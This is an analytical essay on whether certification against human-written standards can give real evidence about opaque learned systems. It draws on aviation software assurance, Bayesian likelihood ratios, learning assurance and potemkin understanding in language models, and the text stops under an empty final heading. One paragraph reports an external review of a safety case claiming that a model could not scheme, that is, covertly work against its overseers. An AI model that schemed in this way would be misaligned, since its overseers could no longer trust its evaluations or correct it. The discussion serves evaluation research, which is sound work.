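# Can certification against human-written standards check machine-learned systems whose reasoning is opaque?

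## What a certificate claims, and what it means for a system to be opaque

In certification, an independent body checks something against written requirements and states in writing that it meets them. People rely on certificates for electrical appliances, aircraft software and food factories, which they could not check themselves. Governments and standards bodies are now extending certification to learned systems, whose behaviour comes from parameters that a training procedure has fitted to data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. The requirements are human-legible, meaning that a person can read one and judge whether a system has met it. The workings of a large learned system are not legible in this way, even to its makers. Whether a certificate can still be good evidence about such a system depends on what certifiers claim when they issue it and on what people cannot understand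 about the system's workings.

### Standards, certificates and audits

A standard is a document that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use and that a recognised body has approved by consensus. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguish performance standards from design standards. A performance standard for a water pipe sets the pressure the pipe must withstand and a test for it, and leaves the material to the manufacturer. A design standard prescribes copper of a given gauge and diameter, so a stainless steel pipe does not comply even if it holds water just as well.

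They also give an example of a standard that misses its purpose. Suppose a buyer wants to know that a coffee pot is electrically safe, but the standard covers the cord and omits the heating element. Every pot could meet this standard, and the certifier could work honestly and carefully, without the buyer learning whether her pot is safe.

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the source of the field's vocabulary, defines conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". A specified requirement is a need or expectation that someone has stated, in detail or in general terms. Testing, inspection and audit are ways of gathering the evidence. An audit, which may or may not lead to a certificate, involves obtaining relevant information and evaluating it objectively against requirements that the parties have fixed beforehand.

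ISO/IEC call the final statement a "declaration" when the supplier makes it. It is a certification when the body making it is independent of the supplier and has no interest in the object as a user. An outside consultant who works under the supplier's control still counts as the supplier. Accreditation is a third party's statement that a certifier or testing laboratory is competent and impartial. Carnahan and Phelps write that suppliers' declarations generally serve where the consequences of nonconformity are low. ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, recommends certification where the risks of non-compliance are high, and notes that certifiers often keep checking after issuing a certificate, a practice known as surveillance.

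Certificates also differ in what they cover, and readers easily mistake one kind for another. A product certificate covers a thing, such as a model of coffee pot. A process certificate covers a way of doing something, such as sterilising surgical instruments. A management-system certificate covers how an organisation runs itself. An auditor reads the organisation's policies and procedures, compares them with a standard such as ISO 9001 for quality management, and checks whether staff follow them. A well-run factory will probably make decent coffee pots, but an auditor can certify its management without testing one.

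The best-known management standard for artificial intelligence is ISO/IEC 42001. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), which tests an assessment catalogue on software that reads emotions from faces, warns that a certificate under this standard does not establish compliance with the European Union's AI Act, because the standard contains no technical specification for individual systems. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) proposes separate certificates for the management system and the product. This would at least make it harder for a buyer to mistake good management for a good product.

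Even a product certificate claims less than many of its readers suppose. The certifier vouches that the stated requirements hold within a stated scope, and ISO/IEC add that this gives no contractual or legal guarantee by itself. Safety engineers use "assurance" to mean something stronger, justified confidence that a system will not fail in a stated way more often than a stated rate. A certificate provides that assurance only if the certifier checked the requirements properly and a system that meets them will seldom fail. The second condition is the one that fails in the coffee pot example, and it is harder to justify for learned systems.

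### How training produces a system without readable rules

*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge et al., 2021) describes ordinary programming as deductive, since the programmer writes the rules that govern the system's behaviour. Machine learning is inductive because it derives those rules from examples.

A neural network might judge from a photograph whether a pedestrian is standing in the road. Its input is a long list of numbers that record the brightness of each pixel. The network consists of layers of computing units. Each unit takes the numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products and passes on a result, often only if the sum exceeds a threshold. The last layer outputs one number, which the makers interpret as the probability that a pedestrian is in the road.

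The weights start out random, so the network's answers are useless at first. In training, the computer runs the network on a photograph that people have already labeled with the right answer and measures the error. It uses calculus to work out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would reduce the error, adjusts all the weights a little accordingly, and moves on to the next photograph. After very many rounds, the errors are small. Nobody chose the weights or wrote down what a pedestrian looks like.

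In ordinary code, an assessor might find a line such as "if the speed exceeds 50, sound the alarm", which names its quantities and which she can compare with a requirement. In the finished network, she finds that the connection between two units somewhere in the middle has a weight of 0.0173. This weight doesn't stand for a recognizable quantity such as speed. Its effect depends on thousands of other weights and on the photograph being processed, and the unit it feeds contributes to many different outputs. So she cannot trace each piece of the network back to the requirement it serves, as assessors normally do with software. She can see every weight, and with enough time she could redo the whole calculation by hand and get the network's answer, but she would still not know why the network gave that answer.

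### Kinds of opacity

A system is opaque when people cannot tell from its workings why it produces its outputs. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy, the observer's lack of technical training, and the scale and complexity of machine learning.

The distinction matters to a certifier because the remedies differ. A company may keep its model secret to protect an investment or to stop people from gaming it, but a confidentiality agreement can still give an auditor access. An auditor who cannot read code can hire someone who can. Neither remedy helps with a model that even the experts who built it cannot understand. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018), which adapts Burrell's scheme for lawyers, points out that secrecy and the need for expertise are old problems that have little to do with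 machine learning in particular.

What does set learned models apart, in their view, is a pair of properties that earlier writers had run together. They call a model inscrutable when its rules are "so complex, numerous, and interdependent that they defy practical inspection". Their minimum test of understanding, which they take from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, is whether a person can run the model in her head and say what output a given input would produce. Four mathematical properties decide how soon she gives up:

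- Linearity. If each extra year in a job adds the same number of points to a credit score, she can extrapolate from two or three cases.
- Monotonicity. If more years in the job never lower the score, she at least knows the direction of every change.
- Continuity. A model that is not continuous can jump: one more week in the job, and the score collapses.
- Dimensionality, the number of variables. People can picture a relation between two or three quantities on a graph, and beyond that they lose track of how the variables interact.

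The pedestrian network combines thousands of variables in a nonlinear way, and brightening one pixel may not always push the answer in the same direction. A network can also construct features for which people have no concept or word, a difficulty that Selbst and Barocas mention but largely set aside. It matters less for the decisions they mainly write about, such as credit, because experts choose the variables by hand and a variable is something like "length of employment". In networks that process images or language, training produces most of the internal features.

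A model can also be easy to follow and still make no sense. Selbst and Barocas call such a model nonintuitive. Their example, borrowed from the legal scholar Paul Ohm, is a marketer who knows which style of shoe to advertise to people from the fruit they eat at breakfast. The rule is simple and anyone could apply it, but without an explanation of why fruit should predict shoes, no one can judge by reasoning alone whether it is sound or an accident of the data. They argue that insisting on causes instead of correlations does not help much, since the true causes of human behaviour can be just as strange.

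An auditor cannot say what rule an inscrutable model follows. With a nonintuitive model, she can state the rule exactly and confirm that the system applies it every time, yet still have no idea whether to approve it. Selbst and Barocas conclude that making a model understandable is necessary but not sufficient for evaluating it. This matters for certification because a standard that people can understand gets much of its force from the reader's sense that the requirement relates to the quality she cares about.

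In 2021 Tambon and colleagues wrote that no certification method for machine-learned software existed. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that the major regulatory frameworks require a conformity assessment before deployment but still supply no technical method for carrying one out on a learned system. It proposes testing the system's behaviour without inspecting its internals. A regulator sets an acceptable failure rate and a range of conditions, and a tester then samples the system's behaviour to establish, within a known margin of statistical error, whether the system stays below that rate. Judging whether this or any other procedure is a real check requires an account of what a real check is.

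### When a check is meaningful

A check is meaningful if acceptable systems are much more likely to pass it than unacceptable ones. "Acceptable" has to mean that the system has the quality the standard is meant to secure. If it meant only "meets the written requirements", the standard for the coffee pot's cord would count as a perfect check of the coffee pot.

Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes this exact:

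posterior odds = prior odds × P(pass | acceptable) / P(pass | unacceptable)

The prior odds are the odds that a system is acceptable before anyone has checked it, and the posterior odds are the odds after it has passed. P(pass | acceptable) is the probability that an acceptable system passes, and P(pass | unacceptable) is the probability that an unacceptable one does. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. If the ratio is 1, a pass doesn't change the odds that the system is acceptable.

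Suppose 80 of 100 systems are acceptable, so the prior odds that a system is acceptable are 4 to 1. Two certifiers each pass 95% of the acceptable systems, but the lax one also passes 60% of the unacceptable systems, while the strict one passes 5%.

| | Lax certifier | Strict certifier |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable systems that pass, of 80 | 76 | 76 |
| Unacceptable systems that pass, of 20 | 12 | 1 |
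| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 1.6 | 19 |
| Share of certified systems that are acceptable | 86% | 99% |

The lax certifier's 86% is only six points better than the 80% a buyer would get by picking systems blindly. Of the 88 systems it approves, 12 are bad, compared with one of the 77 the strict certifier approves. The lax certifier's 86% also depends on most systems being acceptable to begin with. If only 20 of the 100 systems were acceptable, 28% of its approvals would go to acceptable systems, against 83% of the strict certifier's.

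Under the lax certifier, an unacceptable system is eight times as likely to fail as an acceptable one (40% against 5%), so a failure is fairly good evidence that something is wrong. But a certificate records only a pass, which with this certifier is poor evidence that the system is acceptable.

Even a large number of tests can produce a low ratio. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour, and works through a case with 520 trials. The safer system produces a harm once in 2,000 trials on average and the less safe one once in 1,000. A record with no harms is then only about 1.3 times as likely from the safer system. In the market where 80 of 100 systems are acceptable, such a record raises the chance that a system is acceptable from 80% to 84%. One observed harm would lower it to 72%. If the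 less safe system did harm once in 100 trials, the same clean record would multiply the odds by more than 140. The ratio thus depends on both the test and how the bad systems fail, and the latter is usually unknown.

In practice, people can seldom fill in the numbers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports on an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that one of its models was incapable of scheming, meaning covertly working against the people who oversee it. For each claim, the reviewers asked whether the evidence would be more expected if the claim were true than if it were false. They published no likelihood ratios in their main text because the inputs would have been highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the real disagreements were about whether the tests measured the right thing and whether the results would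 carry over to actual use. They still reached verdicts in words, judging, for example, that the test results only weakly confirmed that the model lacked the stealth of a highly capable human under conditions that matter in deployment. Even without numbers, the formula is useful for finding the right question to ask a certifier, which is how often a bad system would have passed.

### The sceptical argument

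The case against certifying learned systems can now be set out in steps.

1. A certificate is informative only if unacceptable systems tend to fail the check behind it.
2. Human-written standards check features that track quality in people and in machines that people have designed.
3. A learned system can show those features while reaching its outputs on other grounds.
4. Auditors cannot read the system's internals to find out whether it does.
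5. So the certificate carries little information about the learned system, and it misleads those who trust it.

Premise 1 is the odds formula in words. Premise 2 is a proposed explanation of why certificates have been worth having until now. No standard can list every way a thing might go wrong, so its writers pick a few features that usually accompany soundness. When a machine is designed, its engineers know why those features accompany soundness, because they built the connection into the design.

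According to Premise 3, no one has arranged this for a learned system. Suppose that most of the pedestrians in the training photographs were on zebra crossings, and that the network learned to respond largely to the stripes. It would do well on any test using photographs from the same collection, but it would miss a man crossing in the middle of the block. Because an unacceptable network can pass such a test, P(pass | unacceptable) rises and the likelihood ratio falls towards 1.

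Premise 4 rules out the obvious solution of opening the network and looking for the stripes. It has to rest on inscrutability, since secrecy and lack of expertise could be fixed with access and training. If better tools overcame inscrutability, a sceptic could fall back on nonintuitiveness and argue that auditors who could read the rule still couldn't tell whether it was a good one.

The conclusion is that the certificate carries little information and that it misleads. The first claim is about evidence, and it follows only if reading the internals is the only way to catch a system like the one that looks for stripes. The second is also about people, because a buyer who knew that the likelihood ratio was 1.6 and acted accordingly would not be misled.

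## How ordinary software is certified, and what changes when the software is learned

Aviation has some of the most demanding software certification. Its central document is DO-178C, published in 2011 by RTCA, an American standards body for aviation electronics. Regulators accept it as a way to show that an aircraft's software is fit to fly. It is one of the best examples of a human-legible standard because each step of development produces something that an assessor can read and compare with the step before.

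### From a hazard to a tested line of code

Before anyone writes software, engineers list the hazards, meaning circumstances with an unacceptably high risk of harm. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes one common method, in which engineers consider what would happen if each of the system's outputs were late, wrong or absent. The worst outcome then determines the software's level, from A, where a failure could bring down the aircraft, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. DO-178C sets 71 objectives for level A and 26 for level D.

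Suppose a car must brake for pedestrians. The hazard analysis finds that the car could hit someone if the brake command comes late or never. So the engineers write a requirement that the car brake when a pedestrian is in its path and closer than the stopping distance. They also have to argue that a car meeting this requirement would be safe, given assumptions about the environment, such as how well the tyres grip a wet road. Bloomfield and Rushby think such assumptions are often the most fault-prone part of the whole job.

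The designers next break the requirement into low-level requirements, which have to be so detailed that a programmer can write the code from them without further information. One gives the formula for the stopping distance, and another tells the programmer what to compare it with. The programmer then writes something like this:

`if pedestrian_ahead and distance < stopping_distance: brake()`

The project's records link this line of code to its low-level requirement, the low-level requirement to the original requirement, and the original requirement to the hazard. An assessor can follow these links in both directions, which engineers call traceability. She follows them down to confirm that every requirement has code, and up to confirm that every line of code serves a requirement.

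Testers derive their tests from the requirements and then measure structural coverage, which is the share of the code those tests run. At level C the tests must run every statement. At level B they must also make every decision come out both ways, and at level A testers must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Three tests do this for the braking line: a pedestrian close ahead, a short distance reading with no pedestrian, and a pedestrian far away. Only the first should trigger the brakes.

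Coverage is useful for finding code that nobody asked for. Suppose a programmer left in a line that disables the brakes while a mechanic's laptop is plugged in. No requirement mentions laptops, so no test based on the requirements runs the line, and the coverage report flags it. Someone then reads the line and decides whether a requirement is missing, a test is missing or the line should be removed.

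Bloomfield and Rushby reduce this to three checks. Engineers must show that the specifications satisfy the requirements (intent), that the code satisfies the specifications (correctness), and that any code not derived from a requirement does no unacceptable harm (innocuity). All three checks require someone to know what each part of the program is for.

The method can still fail, because code can trace perfectly to a bad requirement. Bloomfield and Rushby list the flawed control software of Boeing's 737 MAX among their examples of system failures, in which parts that each meet their requirements can combine to cause a disaster. Traceability still gives engineers a place to look for the mistake.

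### Why the method needs understanding as well as tests

Aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that engineers expect none in the whole operating life of an aircraft type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes, which means no more than about one failure in a billion hours. Testing alone can't demonstrate such a rate, because it would take around 115,000 years. DO-178C requires evidence that people understand what they have built and have checked it, rather than a measured failure rate for the software. It requires more evidence when the possible harm is worse.

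Understanding how software works can support a claim about its failure rate, because software does not wear out and fails when circumstances trigger a fault that was there all along. A reason to think that it has no faults is therefore also a reason to think that it will not fail. Suppose the engineers who examined the design are 95% confident that it has no faults. Testing then has to deal only with the other 5%. Under conservative Bayesian inference, a statistical method that Bloomfield and Rushby describe, *n* hours of testing without a failure then make it likely that the software will run for another 10*n* hours without one. If the engineers knew nothing else about the system, the same test would give only even odds of another *n* hours without a failure.

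That factor of ten makes certification practical. A small fleet might fly 100,000 hours in its first year, so 10,000 hours of testing would be enough to begin, and each year without failures would justify flying more hours the next. The starting figure of 95% is a judgment, however. Nobody can calculate it from the standard's objectives, and the best argument for it is that certified aircraft have been very safe. But engineers can at least base the judgment on their examination of the design. If they could learn nothing from examining it, they could no longer justify the 95%, or the factor of ten that depends on it.

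### The same requirement in a trained network

The braking code depends on a variable called `pedestrian_ahead`. In a self-driving car, its value comes from a trained network like the one that judged photographs in the previous section. Engineers use a network because nobody knows how to write rules that identify a person from pixels. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) lists perception in poor visibility among the problems that conventional engineering cannot readily solve. Learned components therefore tend to be used where engineers cannot write a complete specification.

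Hazard analysis still works fairly well when the software is learned. Engineers can ask what happens if the network's answer is late, wrong or absent without knowing how the network arrives at it. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding questions for AI, such as what happens if an output is biased or is a lie.

The difficulty starts at the next level of requirements, where somebody has to define a pedestrian. A definition that requires two legs and an upright posture leaves out a man in a wheelchair and a child who has fallen over. Developers avoid writing a definition by collecting photographs that people have labeled. These photographs are examples of what the requirement means, and the network may classify cases they don't cover in ways no person would.

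A fatal crash shows how much can depend on such categories. On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier and classified her as a vehicle. Its lidar, which measures distance with laser light, then switched between "vehicle" and "other", and later between "bicycle" and "unknown", so the car's software never established where she was heading. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute much of this to an especially poor method of combining the sensors' data, so the crash does not clearly count against learned perception. They add that developers now use better methods, but that nobody knows how to provide assurance for those either.

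Traceability also fails when the software is learned. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aerospace standards, has been working on machine learning since 2019. Its presentation to the US aviation regulator, SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), contrasts source code that engineers can trace to functional requirements with a machine-developed low-level design that they cannot trace directly. For example, engineers cannot trace the weight of 0.0173 in the pedestrian network to any particular requirement.

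High code coverage means almost nothing for a neural network, because the code that runs it is a short set of loops that multiply and add, and a single photograph can execute nearly all of it. Researchers have therefore tried measuring coverage by units, counting a unit as covered if at least one test switches it on. But suppose one unit responds to the stripes of a zebra crossing. If the test photographs switch it on, the report marks it as covered and nobody has a reason to ask what it does. If it stays off, the report flags it, but the assessor can't read the unit to find out why it is there.

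Counting combinations of units doesn't help either. A network with 300 units, each either on or off, could have up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns of activity, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Ordinary programs can also have far more paths than anyone could test, but assessors can reason about them one line at a time because each line has a known job. A network has no equivalent parts for assessors to reason about.

This also defeats the search for unintended functions. The innocuity check covered only a few leftover lines in the braking program, but an assessor could not trace any of the network's weights to a requirement, so the check would have to cover all of them. She would have to show that the whole network does no unacceptable harm, which is what she set out to determine.

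The requirements also change when software is learned. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, describe three sources of error in learning. The chosen type of network may be unable to represent the right rule exactly, the training examples are only a sample of the world, and training may stop short of the best weights available. Because some error is normal, engineers can't require the network to detect every pedestrian. They must instead require it to detect something like 99% of pedestrians in photographs of a given kind.

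That requirement is still easy to understand, but it leaves out which 1% the network misses. A network that scores 99% and misses single frames at random poses little danger, since the chance of missing the same person ten frames in a row is one in 10²⁰. A network with the same score that misses people who cross away from the stripes may miss one man in every frame until the car hits him.

### Whether a network is a glass box

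Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that developers cannot currently understand learned components well enough for high assurance. Developers arrive at a network's workings by experimenting on a limited set of examples, and the resulting network is opaque to detailed study. In the June 2025 revision of their report, Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that researchers have begun to link clusters of artificial neurons to recognizable concepts, but they consider this still some way from what assurance needs.

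Their claim is a judgment about existing methods, so better methods could overturn it. It also concerns only the network as a component. They think engineers can still build a dependable system around one by using simpler software to guard the network.

The people who would have to do the certifying had already reached a similar diagnosis. Delseny and colleagues come largely from companies such as Airbus, Renault, Thales and the French railway SNCF, and they name seven challenges, which in the case of the pedestrian network come to roughly this:

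- Probabilistic assessment: estimating how often the network will fail.
- Resilience: keeping the car safe when it does.
- Specifiability: writing down completely what the network should do.
- Data quality and representativeness: making sure that the labels are right and that the photographs resemble what the car will meet.
- Explainability: making the network's behaviour understandable to the people who must judge it.
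- Robustness: coping with abnormal inputs, such as the view through a dirty lens.
- Verifiability: being able to check that the network meets its requirements.

Engineers of ordinary software also worry about failure rates, resilience and robustness. The challenge of data is mostly new. DO-178C more or less takes for granted that software can be specified, explained and verified. The group compiled this list considering only the easiest case, a network that learns from labeled examples and stops learning before anyone uses it.

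*Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021) is more optimistic. It proposes a certification procedure on behalf of TÜV Austria, a testing and certification company, and a university institute in Linz. The paper argues that the public is wrong to think of learned systems as black boxes. It calls neural networks "glass boxes" because anyone with access can inspect them and reproduce every numerical operation. It claims that this makes it possible to certify a network, whereas certifying a true black box would be impossible.

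Looking inside is still useful. An auditor can confirm that the developers implemented the training method correctly and that they measured performance on fresh data. Winter and colleagues warn against the mistake of measuring it on the training data. The auditor can also use general mathematical facts about the model. If she knows that the model computes a continuous function, for instance, she can infer something about very similar photographs from a test on one. With a real black box, she could not assume even that.

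How much she can learn from it depends on how fast the output can change. Bloomfield and Rushby point to adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change a classifier's answer, often drastically. A continuous function can still be steep enough for this to happen.

The larger problem is that an auditor can see every number in a network without knowing what the numbers do. If she is given two networks, one that recognizes people and one that relies on the stripes, she can reproduce every calculation in both. A check that requires only reproducible calculations would pass both the good network and the bad one, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

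Winter and colleagues say that the interactions between operations make it infeasible for people to understand the decision process as a whole, and they deliberately leave interpretability out of their definition of a white box. Their procedure requires a sound training method and a minimum level of performance that the developers have established statistically, and they limit it to low-risk applications. This may well be a sensible certificate, but its evidence about behaviour comes from tests, and being able to inspect the internals adds rather little. The white box therefore does not answer the sceptic's fourth premise, that auditors cannot read the internals.

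### Learning assurance

Regulators have responded by shifting their scrutiny from the finished design to the process that produced it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) developed this approach, which it calls learning assurance, with Daedalean, a Swiss company that makes aircraft vision systems. Engineers often draw software development as a V that goes down from requirements to code and back up through tests of larger and larger parts. Learning assurance adds a second V for data and training, making the diagram a W.

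For the pedestrian network, the process would go roughly as follows. The developers state what the network is for and the conditions in which it has to work. They collect photographs that cover those conditions, check the labels and set some photographs aside. They train the network, record their choices, and then test it on the photographs they set aside to measure generalisation, its ability to do well on cases it has not seen. They also disturb the inputs to see whether the network still performs well, and check that the version running in the car behaves like the one they tested.

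In a paper for a conference of civil aviation directors, EASA (2026) attributes the change to two problems. Developers may be unable to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by passing requirements down from one level to the next, and they cannot separate that behaviour from the data and the learning process. Some traceability survives in another form. An assessor can trace the requirement to detect pedestrians at night to 40,000 photographs taken at night and to a score on some of them, but not to the weights.

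This whole process depends on the operating domain, the stated range of conditions in which the system is approved to operate. For the car, this might be city streets in daylight or rain, at speeds up to 50 km/h. Developers use the domain to decide which data to collect, testers use it to decide what to sample, and buyers use it to see where the certificate stops applying. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) criticises EASA's guidance for making such definitions central without explaining how developers should produce them.

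Even complete guidance would leave a problem, because people describe a domain with the variables they think matter, such as rain, light and speed. Learning assurance would catch the network that relies on stripes only if someone had listed "away from a crossing" as a condition and noticed that the data contained few such photographs. Otherwise, the photographs set aside for testing would have the same gap, and the network would pass. Learning assurance therefore helps catch flaws that someone anticipated, but does much less about rules the network learned that nobody anticipated.

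Bloomfield and Rushby consider this kind of process good practice but not yet an adequate basis for assured perception. They note that training sets are so large that developers often use another AI system to label them, which makes it hard to vouch for their quality. They also complain that much research concerns robustness to small changes rather than accurate perception, which is what people want. A network that is robust in this sense can still consistently fail to see a man in the middle of the block.

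Aviation's rules for machine-learned software were still unfinished in October 2026. EASA published the second issue of its concept paper, the main guidance on learning assurance, in March 2024, but describes it as neither definitive nor detailed guidance. The proposed third issue, open for comments until 12 August 2026, extends the scope to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and to operations with no human user present. The agency proposed its first formal specifications in November 2025. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, by September 2026 it had not yet responded to the public comments or issued a planned second proposal for individual areas of aviation.

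The industry standard is late as well. SAE International and EUROCAE are writing it together, as ARP6983 and ED-324. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments and hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's web page for the working group, *WG-114*, now lists the document as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026, and June 2027 for the supporting material. Carmakers have had a comparable document since December 2024, when ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 on the safety of AI in road vehicles. It is a "publicly available specification", which needs less agreement than a full international standard.

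In the version that SAE International & EUROCAE presented, the first issue of the aviation draft limits learning assurance to systems that learn from labeled examples and stop learning before use. It excludes any function above level C, so developers could not use it for software whose failure might cause a catastrophe. Bloomfield and Rushby associate level C with roughly one failure in a million, a figure they call speculative, compared with the one in a billion required where failure would be catastrophic. The committee and the sceptics therefore do not really disagree about the most dangerous functions, since the committee does not yet offer a way to certify a network for them.

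Companies are trying to certify learned systems. Daedalean has sought a level C certificate for a camera system that uses a neural network to detect other aircraft. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* gave early 2025 as the expected date. By June 2025, regulators had completed two of four audits and the expected date had moved to the end of that year, according to the aviation news outlet AIN (2025). The system assists a pilot, who can still look out of the window for aircraft the network misses.

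## Exams made for people, and failures unlike people's

The pilot who watches for aircraft that Daedalean's camera misses is opaque too, since no examiner traced her neurons to a list of requirements. She passed exams on a small part of what she might meet in the air, and her passengers trust her to handle the rest. If a short exam is good evidence about an opaque person, it might also be good evidence about an opaque network. That depends on why exams work for people. The sceptic's explanation, in the second premise, is that human-written standards check features that track quality in people and in machines that people have designed.

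A good exam needs construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models, using the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The exam's writers choose numbers that people can manage by hand. Language models have tended to struggle with larger numbers, so a high score on this exam would not predict how well they handle those numbers.

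### Why a short exam can certify a person

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that people misunderstand a concept in only a few of the countless possible ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A teacher who knows the usual mistakes can therefore write a few questions that expose them.

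Suppose people misunderstand haikus in only three ways. Some think the middle line has eight syllables, some think any three short lines will do, and some know the syllable pattern but think the poem must be about nature. A teacher shows a student two poems. One is about a frog and has the wrong pattern, 5-8-5, and the other is about a car park and has the right pattern, 5-7-5. A student who rejects the frog poem and accepts the car park poem can't have any of the three misunderstandings.

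There are 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to sort 20 poems into haikus and other poems, and those two correct answers still leave 262,144 of them. The exam works because people sort the poems in only four of these ways, the correct one and the three mistaken ones.

Mancoridis and colleagues state this formally. Let X be the set of all texts relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation is a function f that assigns each text in X a 1 if it is valid and a 0 if it isn't. Let f* be the correct interpretation and F_h the set of interpretations that people can hold. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S, drawn from X, such that:

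if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

In the example, the frog and the car park form a keystone. Let F_l be the set of interpretations that language models can hold. A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation agrees with f* on the whole keystone but disagrees with it somewhere else. The name comes from Potemkin villages, elaborate façades with nothing behind them.

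The paper concludes that an exam made for people is valid for language models if F_l = F_h. This condition is stronger than necessary, since it would be enough that no mistaken interpretation in F_l passed the keystone. But checking that would require knowing what is in F_l. Teachers know their students' mistakes from long experience, and nobody has a comparable list for language models.

In *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) propose an explanation of why people look for understanding. We want a pilot or a doctor to remain competent in unfamiliar conditions, but observing this directly takes a long time, and most of the record comes from routine days. Understanding is a useful proxy because we can probe it in a conversation. People also need to display their understanding to earn trust and to pass it on to students, which pushes it towards a few principles that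 they can state. A system trained only to predict accurately is under no such pressure. Queloz and Beckmann expect it to drift towards "opaque understanding", which predicts well but is too complex to read. If they are right, the link between explaining something well and doing it well comes in large part from human social life, and there is no particular reason to expect it in a network.

Human exams are less reliable than the formal definition suggests. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critique on LessWrong, points out that students memorise definitions and pass exams without understanding much. They plainly do, and a strict keystone probably doesn't exist for most subjects. But premise 2 requires only a tendency. An exam as selective as the strict certifier in the first section would be far from a keystone but still very informative.

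### Models that can define a concept and can't use it

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven language models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. They used definition as the first test of understanding, because a person who can define a haiku can normally recognise one. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, and each model then had to use the concepts it had defined.

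| Task | Reported potemkin rate | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classify: decide whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Generate: write an example under given constraints | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit: change an example so that it does or doesn't fit | 0.40 | 40% |

The columns differ for classification because random guessing would get half of those questions right. The paper doubles the error rate so that a value of 1 corresponds to guessing. The LessWrong critique objects that this inflates the numbers, but it halves all three rows, although the paper doubled only the first.

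The generation results, which cover 224 cases (seven models on 32 concepts), give a rough likelihood ratio. The models defined the concept correctly in about 211 cases, but in about 84 of those they failed to write a valid example. Even if they also failed in all 13 cases with a wrong definition, a correct definition would multiply the odds of a valid example by only about 1.15, compared with 1.6 for the lax certifier in the first section.

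These figures may exaggerate the problem, because some failures could come from difficulty following several instructions at once. A prompt in the literature part could ask for an example that involves friendship, uses dialogue and includes the word "gravity". In the psychology part, the models had to illustrate two biases while avoiding a third. Bean and colleagues therefore recommend testing such side skills separately.

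The paper also didn't measure a human baseline, although its appendix shows failures that its authors think no person who understood the concept would make. People might do worse than the authors expect on the psychology questions, where three psychologists voted on whether posts from a Reddit forum showed a given bias. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) asked 117 people to answer questions from nine published tests of social and moral judgment and similar skills. On average, people agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time. On telling supportive remarks from unsupportive ones, they agreed 45% of the time, which is worse than chance. These results have little bearing on the haiku questions, but some of the models' "errors" about biases may be disagreements that people would have too.

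Lengthening the exam brought only modest gains. Mancoridis and colleagues simulated a stricter exam, in which a model had to define a concept and also classify several examples correctly, and then checked whether it could answer ten more questions. When asked separately to classify an example or deliberate non-example they had written, models contradicted themselves 11% of the time on average. The figure was 32% for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and under 2% for the newer o3-mini.

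All these models date from early 2025 or before. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested ten models, most of them newer, on 491 concepts. It measured whether a model agrees with itself rather than whether it is right, so its results can't show whether the potemkin rate has fallen. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.89 when they judged a single example they had written and 0.60 when they judged a list of examples.

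More surprisingly, in medicine, the models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more of the mistakes that doctors had confirmed in an earlier collection of AI medical advice. This correlation is weak evidence, because it covers only ten models and disappears within any single model. It is still a reason not to use self-agreement as a substitute exam, since a model can apply a faulty idea consistently.

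*Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (2026) reworded questions from an exam that certifies people, using only questions that models had answered correctly. The changes, such as substituting synonyms, kept the meaning the same. GPT-5 got 482 of the 515 reworded questions right, or 93.6%. A model that had only memorised the questions would presumably have done much worse. But the 33 mistakes are odd, because GPT-5 had answered each of those questions correctly in its original wording. Correct answers to reworded exam questions also don't show that the model can test software.

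### The argument from alien reasoning

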